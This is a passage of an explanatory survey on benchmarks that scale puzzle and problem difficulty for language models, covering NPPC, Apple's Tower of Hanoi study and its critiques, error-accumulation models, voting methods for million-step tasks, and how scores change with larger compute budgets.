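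*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) uses existing theorem provers and planning programs as verifiers. These programs sometimes stall, so the generator stops them after a time limit. The limit increases with the difficulty level because a fixed one would tend to discard the hardest problems. The generator also limits how often the same answer appears in a batch. If 90% of a batch of yes-or-no problems had the answer "yes", a model could score 90% by always answering "yes". Lacombe and colleagues warn that a small share of their problems may still contain errors.

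A verifier can have bugs too. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks such as working out which claims survive in a set of arguments that attack and defend one another. They recomputed the stored results with a second, separately written program. The two agreed in all 11,400 evaluations, and rescoring the models with the second program changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

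Wording can also change the scores. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) took 12 NP-complete problems and a closely related problem in P for each, and had a language model rewrite the statements until a panel of other models failed. Automatic checks, such as running a reference solution on the examples in the text, were meant to keep the problem itself the same, but reviewers found that 20 of 480 sampled rewrites had changed the task or introduced an error. The rewriting lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on the NP-complete problems and by 29.6 points on the problems in P. Ordinary rewording probably has a smaller effect, since these versions were chosen because models failed on them. Still, a tester who changes the wording between rungs could mistake its effect for added difficulty.

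### The NP-complete ladder of 2025

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC), set out to build a benchmark that could keep getting harder as models improved. They set four requirements:

- The generator can keep raising the complexity of the problems.
- It can make unlimited new instances at each level, so that memorizing answers doesn't help.
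- A program can check answers efficiently at any size.
- The problem types matter in real applications, rather than being puzzles or rare edge cases.

NPPC uses NP-complete problems because their solutions are hard to find in general but quick to check. It has 25 problem types, and the 12 core types include 3-SAT, the traveling salesman problem, graph coloring and bin packing. Every instance is built to have at least one solution. The model has to write one out, because it could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains a short problem description, worked examples, the instance to solve and a required answer format.

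Yang and colleagues set ten levels for each core problem and tested each model on 90 instances per level, in three batches of 30. Across all the core problems, this comes to 10,800 instances per model. With 90 instances, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a small difference between neighboring levels could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models, which are now several generations old. All did worse as the level rose, and at level 10 their accuracy was around or below 10%. On 3-SAT, most of the models run through online services started at 80% or more and ended near zero, while DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly and ended at 15% or less. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the shortest common superstring problem, which asks for a short string that contains every string on a list. It solved more than half of the level-10 instances,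 while every other model solved less than 20%. The prompts at that level exceeded 50,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues attribute the result to Claude's ability to handle long inputs.

The top of the 3-SAT ladder is not hard for a conventional solver. The ladder runs from 5 variables and 5 clauses to 80 variables and 80 clauses, always with one clause per variable, whereas the hardest random formulas have about 4.27. According to Jia and colleagues, a simple form of DPLL has a reasonable chance of solving a random formula without backtracking when there are fewer than about 2.67 clauses per variable. Even a random assignment satisfies five random clauses 51% of the time and 80 random clauses about once in 44,000 tries, and a computer can make that many tries almost instantly. The models' failures at level 10 therefore suggest trouble keeping track of 80 clauses more than trouble with a demanding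 search.

Other core problems are even smaller. The bandwidth problem is to number the points in a network so that connected points get nearby numbers. Its top level has eight points, so there are only 40,320 possible numberings.

The table shows each online model's overall score and its average number of output tokens across the 10,800 problems. Yang and colleagues give the DeepSeek costs in yuan, which are converted here at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

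| Model | Overall score | Output tokens per problem | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 8,900 | about $233 |
| o3-mini | 51% | 10,300 | $522 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 1,000 | $269 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 43% | 2,900 | about $45 |
| o1-mini | 34% | 3,300 | $189 |
| DeepSeek-V3, original version | 33% | 1,500 | about $27 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 700 | $155 |
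| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 900 | $10 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within two points of o3-mini using a tenth as many output tokens, so token use alone doesn't explain the ranking. The costs range from $10.31 to $522.48 because o3-mini wrote nearly 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o-mini, and each token cost seven times as much.

As the problems became harder, the stronger models first used more tokens and then fewer. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure of reasoning. Some of DeepSeek-R1's transcripts fit this interpretation, because the model mentioned how long it had already spent and then guessed. In others, it tried to adapt the solution of a worked example in the prompt. But the researchers didn't test the same problems with different token budgets, so the drop doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have helped. The budget clearly mattered for QwQ-32B, which could use only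 7,500 tokens. Most of its errors on 3-SAT were unreadable answers, mainly because it ran out of tokens before finishing.

Yang and colleagues planned to add newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, but no rerun with models from 2026 seems to have appeared. The closest recent evidence comes from Sayeedi and colleagues, who had models write programs to solve the problems instead of answering in text. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, solved 68.4% of the NP-complete statements and 94.4% of the related ones in P. Across models, giving the programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on the NP-complete statements only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so most failures came from faulty programs, not slow ones. We can infer little from these results about how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on NPPC, but NP-complete problems were still harder for it than similar problems in P.

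### Is it circular to set levels using model results?

Yang and colleagues chose NPPC's settings by hand, then adjusted the levels using results from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, both of which are also in the final comparison. They aimed for more than 90% success at level 1 and less than 10% at level 10. They say this is not circular because the results only help to order settings of similar difficulty and to keep the range from being too easy or too hard for every model, and don't define what makes a problem hard.

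This defense works for some of the findings. We can tell without a model that a problem with 80 variables and 80 clauses is harder than one with five of each. The adjustment also doesn't determine which model does best.

It doesn't work for the headline result. If the models had scored 40% at level 10, the designers would have had reason to make that level harder, so a score below 10% partly reflects where they chose to stop. The other models were already doing badly on the superstring problem, so the designers didn't make it any harder for Claude. The result shows that the generator can produce problems these models fail, but it doesn't establish a natural limit on their reasoning.

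Model results also seem to have decided some of the level orders. In the subset sum problem, one of the 13 outside the core, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a target. With 160 numbers, raising the maximum value from 1,000 to 1,600 moves the problem up one level, but with 200 numbers, raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 moves the problem down one level. No rule that treats larger values as consistently harder, or consistently easier, gives both orders. If such an order was based on DeepSeek-R1's failures, the model's lower score on the higher level would not be a finding.

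A better test is to set the levels with one model and see whether the order holds for others. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, did this with 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean. They adjusted the generators until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, then tested 15 other models. After they excluded three models that solved almost nothing, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. When they recalibrated four of the tasks with two other reference models, the order held in seven of eight cross-checks. The order also held for newly generated puzzles in all eight tasks they checked.

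A ladder calibrated on one model can usually order problems for other models, but its percentages don't apply to them. GPT-5.5 averaged 85% across the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52%. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones, so ordering those puzzles by size would have given a different ladder.

### Do the higher rungs turn out to be harder?

Designers can also choose the settings without model results and check the order of difficulty afterwards. Creus Castanyer, Berseth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentick* for 37 tasks set in small grid worlds, such as mazes and locked-door puzzles. Each task has four levels, and the higher levels have larger grids, more objects and other complications. Four agents played 25 random versions of each task at each level. The table gives their average success rates in percent.

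| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on example solutions | 64.7 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| PPO, trained from scratch by trial and error | 60.6 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 10.4 |

Success falls at every step for all four agents, which is good evidence for the order of the levels because the agents learned in such different ways. The last step is less certain for the original Qwen3.5-4B, since its drop is only 1.2 points and could be chance with 925 attempts per level. The success rates are averages over all the tasks, so the order may be wrong for some of them.

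Deveci and colleagues say their 15 configurations represent "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Success rates still fell between the first five configurations and the last five, from 88.1% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 57.5% to 35.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But once they controlled for the structural properties of the problems, the configuration number had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. A tester could therefore order these problems by the properties directly. Each configuration also has only eight problems per task, too few to tell whether, for example, configuration 8 is harder than configuration 7.

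Some ladders need finer steps than whole numbers allow. Going from three variables to four may make a problem much harder, but a problem can't have 3.3 variables. Lacombe and colleagues use a continuous difficulty setting with random rounding. If the setting calls for 3.3 variables, the generator uses three 70% of the time and four 30% of the time, so the average difficulty of a large set can change smoothly. They tested GPT-5 on 200 problems per task at each of two settings, 0 and 5. It failed more often at the higher setting on most tasks, but not all. Testing only two settings can't show whether difficulty rises steadily between them.

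### When a language model writes the problems

Programs can generate formulas and mazes, but they are less suited to writing varied competition problems in mathematics and programming. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write such problems, mainly as training data. A model starts with a simple question and makes it harder in up to eight rounds. After each round, other models judge whether the new question is solvable and at least as difficult as the last. The process stops when a question fails either check.

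Models that spent more tokens on writing questions generally produced harder ones, but fewer of these were solvable. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a prompt with strategies for making questions harder, which roughly tripled the tokens it used. The difficulty of its hardest questions, whether solvable or not, rose from 36 to 53 on a relative scale from 0 to 100. Among questions that passed the solvability check, the difficulty of the hardest fell from 49 to 46 on a separate scale of the same kind, so the model was making its questions harder largely by making them impossible. GLM-4.6, a much larger model, used the extra tokens better, and the difficulty of its hardest solvable questions rose from 69 to 78. The new prompt changed the instructions as well as the token count, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of compute.

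The solvability check was also imperfect. Three experts reviewed 200 accepted and rejected questions and found that 82% of the accepted ones were valid. If a tester used such questions as a rung without further checks, even a perfect model might score only about 82%, and the missing 18 points would look like difficulty.

About 10% of the rejected questions were valid. The checking model had marked some of them unsolvable because they were too hard for it, which Peng and colleagues call the "Verifier Paradox". This limits how hard the ladder's problems can get, because the check is most likely to reject the hardest valid questions. A 3-SAT generator with a hidden solution avoids this problem because its verifier only has to check each clause once, however hard the solution was to find.

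## Why did reasoning models seem to collapse on harder puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., Apple, June 2025) describes the best-known experiment with generated puzzles of increasing size. It reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and suggested that these models may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. Critics replied that the experiment had measured output limits and included impossible puzzles. Some of the puzzles were impossible, but output limits can't explain where the collapse began.

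### Four puzzles and a limit of 64,000 tokens

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The solver can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

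Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space between the colors. The two colors have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver has to rearrange stacked blocks into a new arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

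Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested o3-mini, but could not see its reasoning. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens and had no access to code. For each puzzle size, the researchers analyzed 25 samples per model. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all 25 attempts about one time in 14.

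### What happened as the puzzles grew

The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored zero. The pattern was the same when Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model equal total tokens and compared their pass@k.

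The reasoning models began to fail on Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Most of them failed on River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

As puzzles got larger, the models used more reasoning tokens at first, then fewer as they neared the point of collapse, although most attempts were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a built-in limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty. Yang and colleagues had already seen a similar rise and fall on NPPC.

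The researchers also checked the solutions Claude wrote while reasoning. With up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more disks, almost none of its solutions were correct.

In another test, the prompt included the recursive method for Hanoi as pseudocode, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a weakness in following logical steps. Another possible explanation is that the models had already learned the method, a standard programming exercise, so the pseudocode added nothing new. Under either explanation, the models had trouble carrying out the moves, not discovering the method.

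When critics suggested that this result was peculiar to Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. However, the pseudocode for that puzzle only describes a search that tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so a model following it still has to find the solution. The Checker Jumping test is therefore much weaker evidence about execution than the Hanoi test.

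### How many disks fit?

A widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), whose first listed author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Its first version claimed that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' output limits at the sizes where they failed. It assumed that a move takes about five tokens and that the model has to write out the whole sequence again at each step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves:

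tokens ≈ 5 × (2^n − 1)².

From this formula, Opus and Lawsen calculated a maximum of seven or eight disks for a 64,000-token limit, and eight for o3-mini's limit of 100,000. Those numbers are close to where the collapse began, but they don't follow from the formula. Seven disks take 127 moves, which would need 5 × 127², or 80,645, tokens, so only six disks would fit in 64,000. Eight disks would need 325,125 tokens, so only seven would fit in 100,000.

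The formula's assumption that the model writes out a complete list of moves after each move is also wrong. Apple's prompt asked for a complete list with each candidate solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18% of its attempts with a limit of 64,000 tokens, about a fifth of the number required by the formula.

If the output grows in proportion to the number of moves, much larger puzzles fit. The table shows the tokens needed to write one full solution.

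| Disks | Moves | At 5 tokens per move | At 10 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 81,915 | 163,830 |

The largest puzzle whose solution fits in 64,000 tokens has 13 disks at five tokens per move and 12 disks at ten. The later version of the comment accepts this. It assumes that a solution takes ten tokens per move and grows in proportion to the number of moves. It says only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits, and it acknowledges that the collapse comes before those limits. The old calculation is now in an appendix.

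Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated eight tokens per move, which puts a 13-disk solution at 65,528 tokens, just over the token limit. They say this matches the failures Apple reported, but those failures began with about five fewer disks.

Reasoning also uses tokens, so a model that writes the full list of moves once while reasoning and again as its answer needs 81,900 tokens for 12 disks, at ten tokens per move. That exceeds the limit, so the most it can manage is 11 disks. But the limit is large enough to write out the eight-disk solution 25 times. It therefore explains the scores of zero above 13 disks, and perhaps those at 12 and 13, but not the decline between seven and ten.

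Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks and reports where the first mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, when the model had written roughly 1,000 tokens of its answer.

The length of the answer could still have mattered indirectly. Opus and Lawsen cite outputs in which a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. If the prospect of a long answer also led models to cut their reasoning short, this would produce the drop in reasoning tokens that Apple measured. The models would still have failed the task as set, but the drop would not show that further reasoning was useless.

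Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it did not need to give a long answer. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above, with ten trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. These results support Apple's claim that the failures were not due to output length alone.

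### River crossings with no solution

The objection to the larger River Crossing puzzles is correct. Apple used a three-person boat for groups of four or more pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross in one. The original test therefore marked every answer to these puzzles wrong. The revised paper drops them, on the grounds that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle.

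Opus and Lawsen say that the models lost points for recognizing that these puzzles were unsolvable. But a model can answer "impossible" without having worked out that the puzzle is unsolvable. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, without access to code, sometimes called solvable crossings impossible too.

The unsolvable puzzles don't explain why the models Apple tested failed River Crossing with three pairs. Opus and Lawsen argue that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Hanoi takes many routine moves, while River Crossing takes few but requires searching for boatloads that avoid illegal positions and dead ends. This helps explain why a model could make 100 correct moves in Hanoi but go wrong by the fourth in River Crossing.

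Still, the search with three pairs is small. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 2^7 = 128 ways, including the illegal ones, so a model could explore all of them well within 64,000 tokens. Apple had found a real weakness in the models it tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model of the same period, had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back without splitting up any pair, and repeating these two moves gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. With three seats, the solver has to split up pairs and plan more carefully. Ordering the puzzles by the number of pairs would therefore rank some of the easiest as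 harder than some of the hardest.

### How small errors add up

A model can also fail a long puzzle because it makes occasional mistakes. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects an error, it gets all m moves right with probability p^m. The table applies this to Hanoi.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
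| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 44% |

The same calculation works for tokens. A model that is 99.99% accurate on each token has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of getting 10,000 tokens all right. At 99.9% per token, the chance falls to less than 0.005%. Opus and Lawsen give these figures but argue that they don't set a fundamental limit, because a model can notice that a task is too long and take another approach.

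Errors of this kind can make the decline look sudden. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. DeepSeek-R1's 18% at eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy would give about 66% at six disks, 43% at seven, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten. With about 25 attempts at each size, the model would often score zero at both nine and ten disks. A sharp fall therefore doesn't show that the model stops reasoning on large puzzles.

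Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random choices did not cause the collapse, but small errors could still have caused it, because the most likely token can also be wrong. The puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single attempt per size.

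However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. A first mistake around move 40 or move 100 suggests an error rate of about 1% to 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 46% to 73% of the time, but it succeeded almost every time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, build up as the text gets longer. A wrong token appears when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

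accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that accuracy is 63% at some length. The formula predicts 98% at half that length and 22% at double, while independent errors would give 80% and 40%. Accuracy thus stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which is closer to what Apple saw.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models from 2025, using about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula fit the results well in most cases, but deviated systematically in some and failed completely in one. Because they fitted the formula's two numbers separately for each task and model, the good fits are only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, but they do show that a gradual build-up of errors can produce an apparent collapse.

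### Following a plan for thousands of steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied execution separately from planning. Models received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and had to look up a sequence of words and keep a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt.

If errors are independent and a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing a task falls to 50% at ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

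In practice, accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, including the larger models. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not have this problem, perhaps because they worked out each new turn without looking back at their earlier answers. This effect can't explain a model's first mistake, but it makes recovery less likely.

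Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. The table shows the longest sequences that four leading models of 2025 completed with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
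| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step to reach that length. But the test checks only the final total, so a model can correct itself along the way. It can also add the numbers in any order, whereas each move in Hanoi depends on the position left by the previous one.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and called it separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

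For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the correct move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, this leaves an error rate of about one in a billion per move, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle would be practically zero. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle with ten times as many moves takes slightly more than ten times as much compute.

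This calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but they were not fully independent. On some moves, the model made the same mistake more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

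Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. This is evidence against Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' explanation that Gemini failed because large Hanoi positions are inherently more complex. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used prompts close to Apple's originals, while Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy and the previous move, which makes it much easier to continue from the middle of a solution.

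The million-move result shows that a model can complete a long sequence reliably when each step is easy and software corrects the errors. People chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and a program passed the position from one call to the next, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have organized the work itself.

### Mistakes that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same approach fails on Checker Jumping. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, without tools, using a prompt that included a strategy for identifying good moves. On Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly, with an error rate of at most 8% on any move for puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, most moves caused almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes make the wrong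 answer more likely to win.

The difficult moves usually required the model to copy a long row of identical checkers, and it left one out or added one. Different models failed on different moves, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, much as the numbers on the disks do in Hanoi, but they did not test this.

Their own solution, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree. LEAD then combines predictions that started from neighboring positions, since a model that gets a difficult move wrong when it starts there often gets it right when it starts earlier. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with each method.

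| Checkers per side | Moves | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, the success rate jumps up and down as the puzzle gets larger, because a single difficult move can make every attempt fail at one size and not occur at the next. A tester who tried only 15 checkers might report a collapse, even though performance is near-perfect with 16.

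LEAD used about 7.8 million tokens per solution at 15 checkers, more than 100 times Apple's limit. At 17 checkers, where Pushkin and Abbé collected many more votes per move, it used 43.5 million. Apple's models had struggled with four checkers per side, which takes 24 moves. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Pushkin and Abbé supplied a useful strategy and a program that kept track of the game, but the later result shows that 24 moves is not a general limit.

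### Newer models, with and without code

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) that newer models still fail abruptly when they have to write out solutions in full. They tested models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than half once the puzzles passed a size that varied by task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

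Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But they also give the probability of solving Hanoi as p^(2^n − 1), where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks. This formula predicts a sharp drop for any model that makes occasional errors, however it chooses its moves, so we can't tell from the drop alone which explanation is right. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles with the leading models of late 2026.

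By 2025, Hanoi was no longer a serious test for models that could answer with code. Opus and Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and report very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. The objection is fair for Hanoi, but the result does show that a model can produce the correct method and still fail to write out thousands of moves.

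The River Crossing results with code are more informative. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini access to Python, and both solved the puzzles with up to five pairs by searching through the possible positions. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o ran a faulty strategy and submitted an invalid answer. o4-mini's first strategy was also wrong, but it simulated the crossings, detected the failure and solved the puzzle with a method that keeps each pair together. These are individual transcripts, so they don't give a success rate.

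## What happens when the same problems are given more compute?

Apple's researchers made their puzzles larger while keeping the token limit the same, so they couldn't show which failures a higher limit would have prevented. To find out, a tester has to give a model the same problems with different amounts of compute. McFadyen and colleagues did this with models released up to spring 2026, using limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

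### Seven benchmarks and very large budgets

Six models took part in the main experiment: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. They worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 changes to real software projects, which automated tests check
- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check
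- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions, none of them multiple-choice
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations, graded against criteria that physicians wrote

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests on a different but overlapping set of models. Ten models attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Five attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

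In the main experiment, every model ran inside the same simple agent program. Each call to the model allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When an attempt's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, so the attempt could continue far beyond what the model can read at once. The text a model reads counts toward its budget along with the text it writes, so an agent that rereads a long history at every step uses up its budget much faster than it would if only its output counted.

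A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one version of the experiment, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. A second model ended the attempt after three answers in a row that meant the same thing. Each model made five attempts per task in each version. McFadyen and colleagues used two versions because the value of a large budget depends strongly on the feedback a model gets, a point for which they cite *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). In that paper, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an earlier generation of models.

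### How much did the scores rise?

The table compares each benchmark's score at the cap with its score at the largest budget that published tests typically allow. The gains are averages over the six models and both versions of the experiment, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which allows a rough comparison of benchmarks whose budgets grew by very different factors.

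| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

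Average scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each rose by about 12 points, but the gains varied greatly between models, with a spread nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath score covers only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there is about one and a half problems. The problems were also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

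TerminalBench gained almost as much per tenfold increase in compute as FrontierMath. Its total gain was small, but its cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget. SWE-Bench Pro also had a small range, and its score barely moved even after adjusting for that. Its starting point was the highest published limit, 250 steps. Some published tests stop at 50 steps, or about 473,000 tokens, and the table doesn't show how much that lower limit reduces the score.

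HealthBench scores barely rose with a token budget 625 times as large, but the models hardly used the extra tokens. In the runs without feedback, every attempt ended because the model repeated itself, not because it ran out of tokens. These results show that the models soon stopped producing new answers, but not that ten million tokens of work on a medical question would be wasted.

The number of answers a model could submit often mattered more than the token cap. Many published tests allow only one submission, but counting a model's best submission instead of its first raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 17.3 points. The gain was a little over 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, nearly all of the gain came within the typical token budget, and three or four submissions were enough for 90%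 of the gain.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the model knew which answers were wrong and 9.3 when it didn't, so part of the gain may come from eliminating wrong answers rather than from better reasoning. The 9.3-point gain is also overstated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even though the model couldn't tell which one.

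### When has a curve leveled off?

McFadyen and colleagues say that a success curve has reached a plateau when it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap. They estimate the slope from the last doubling of the budget:

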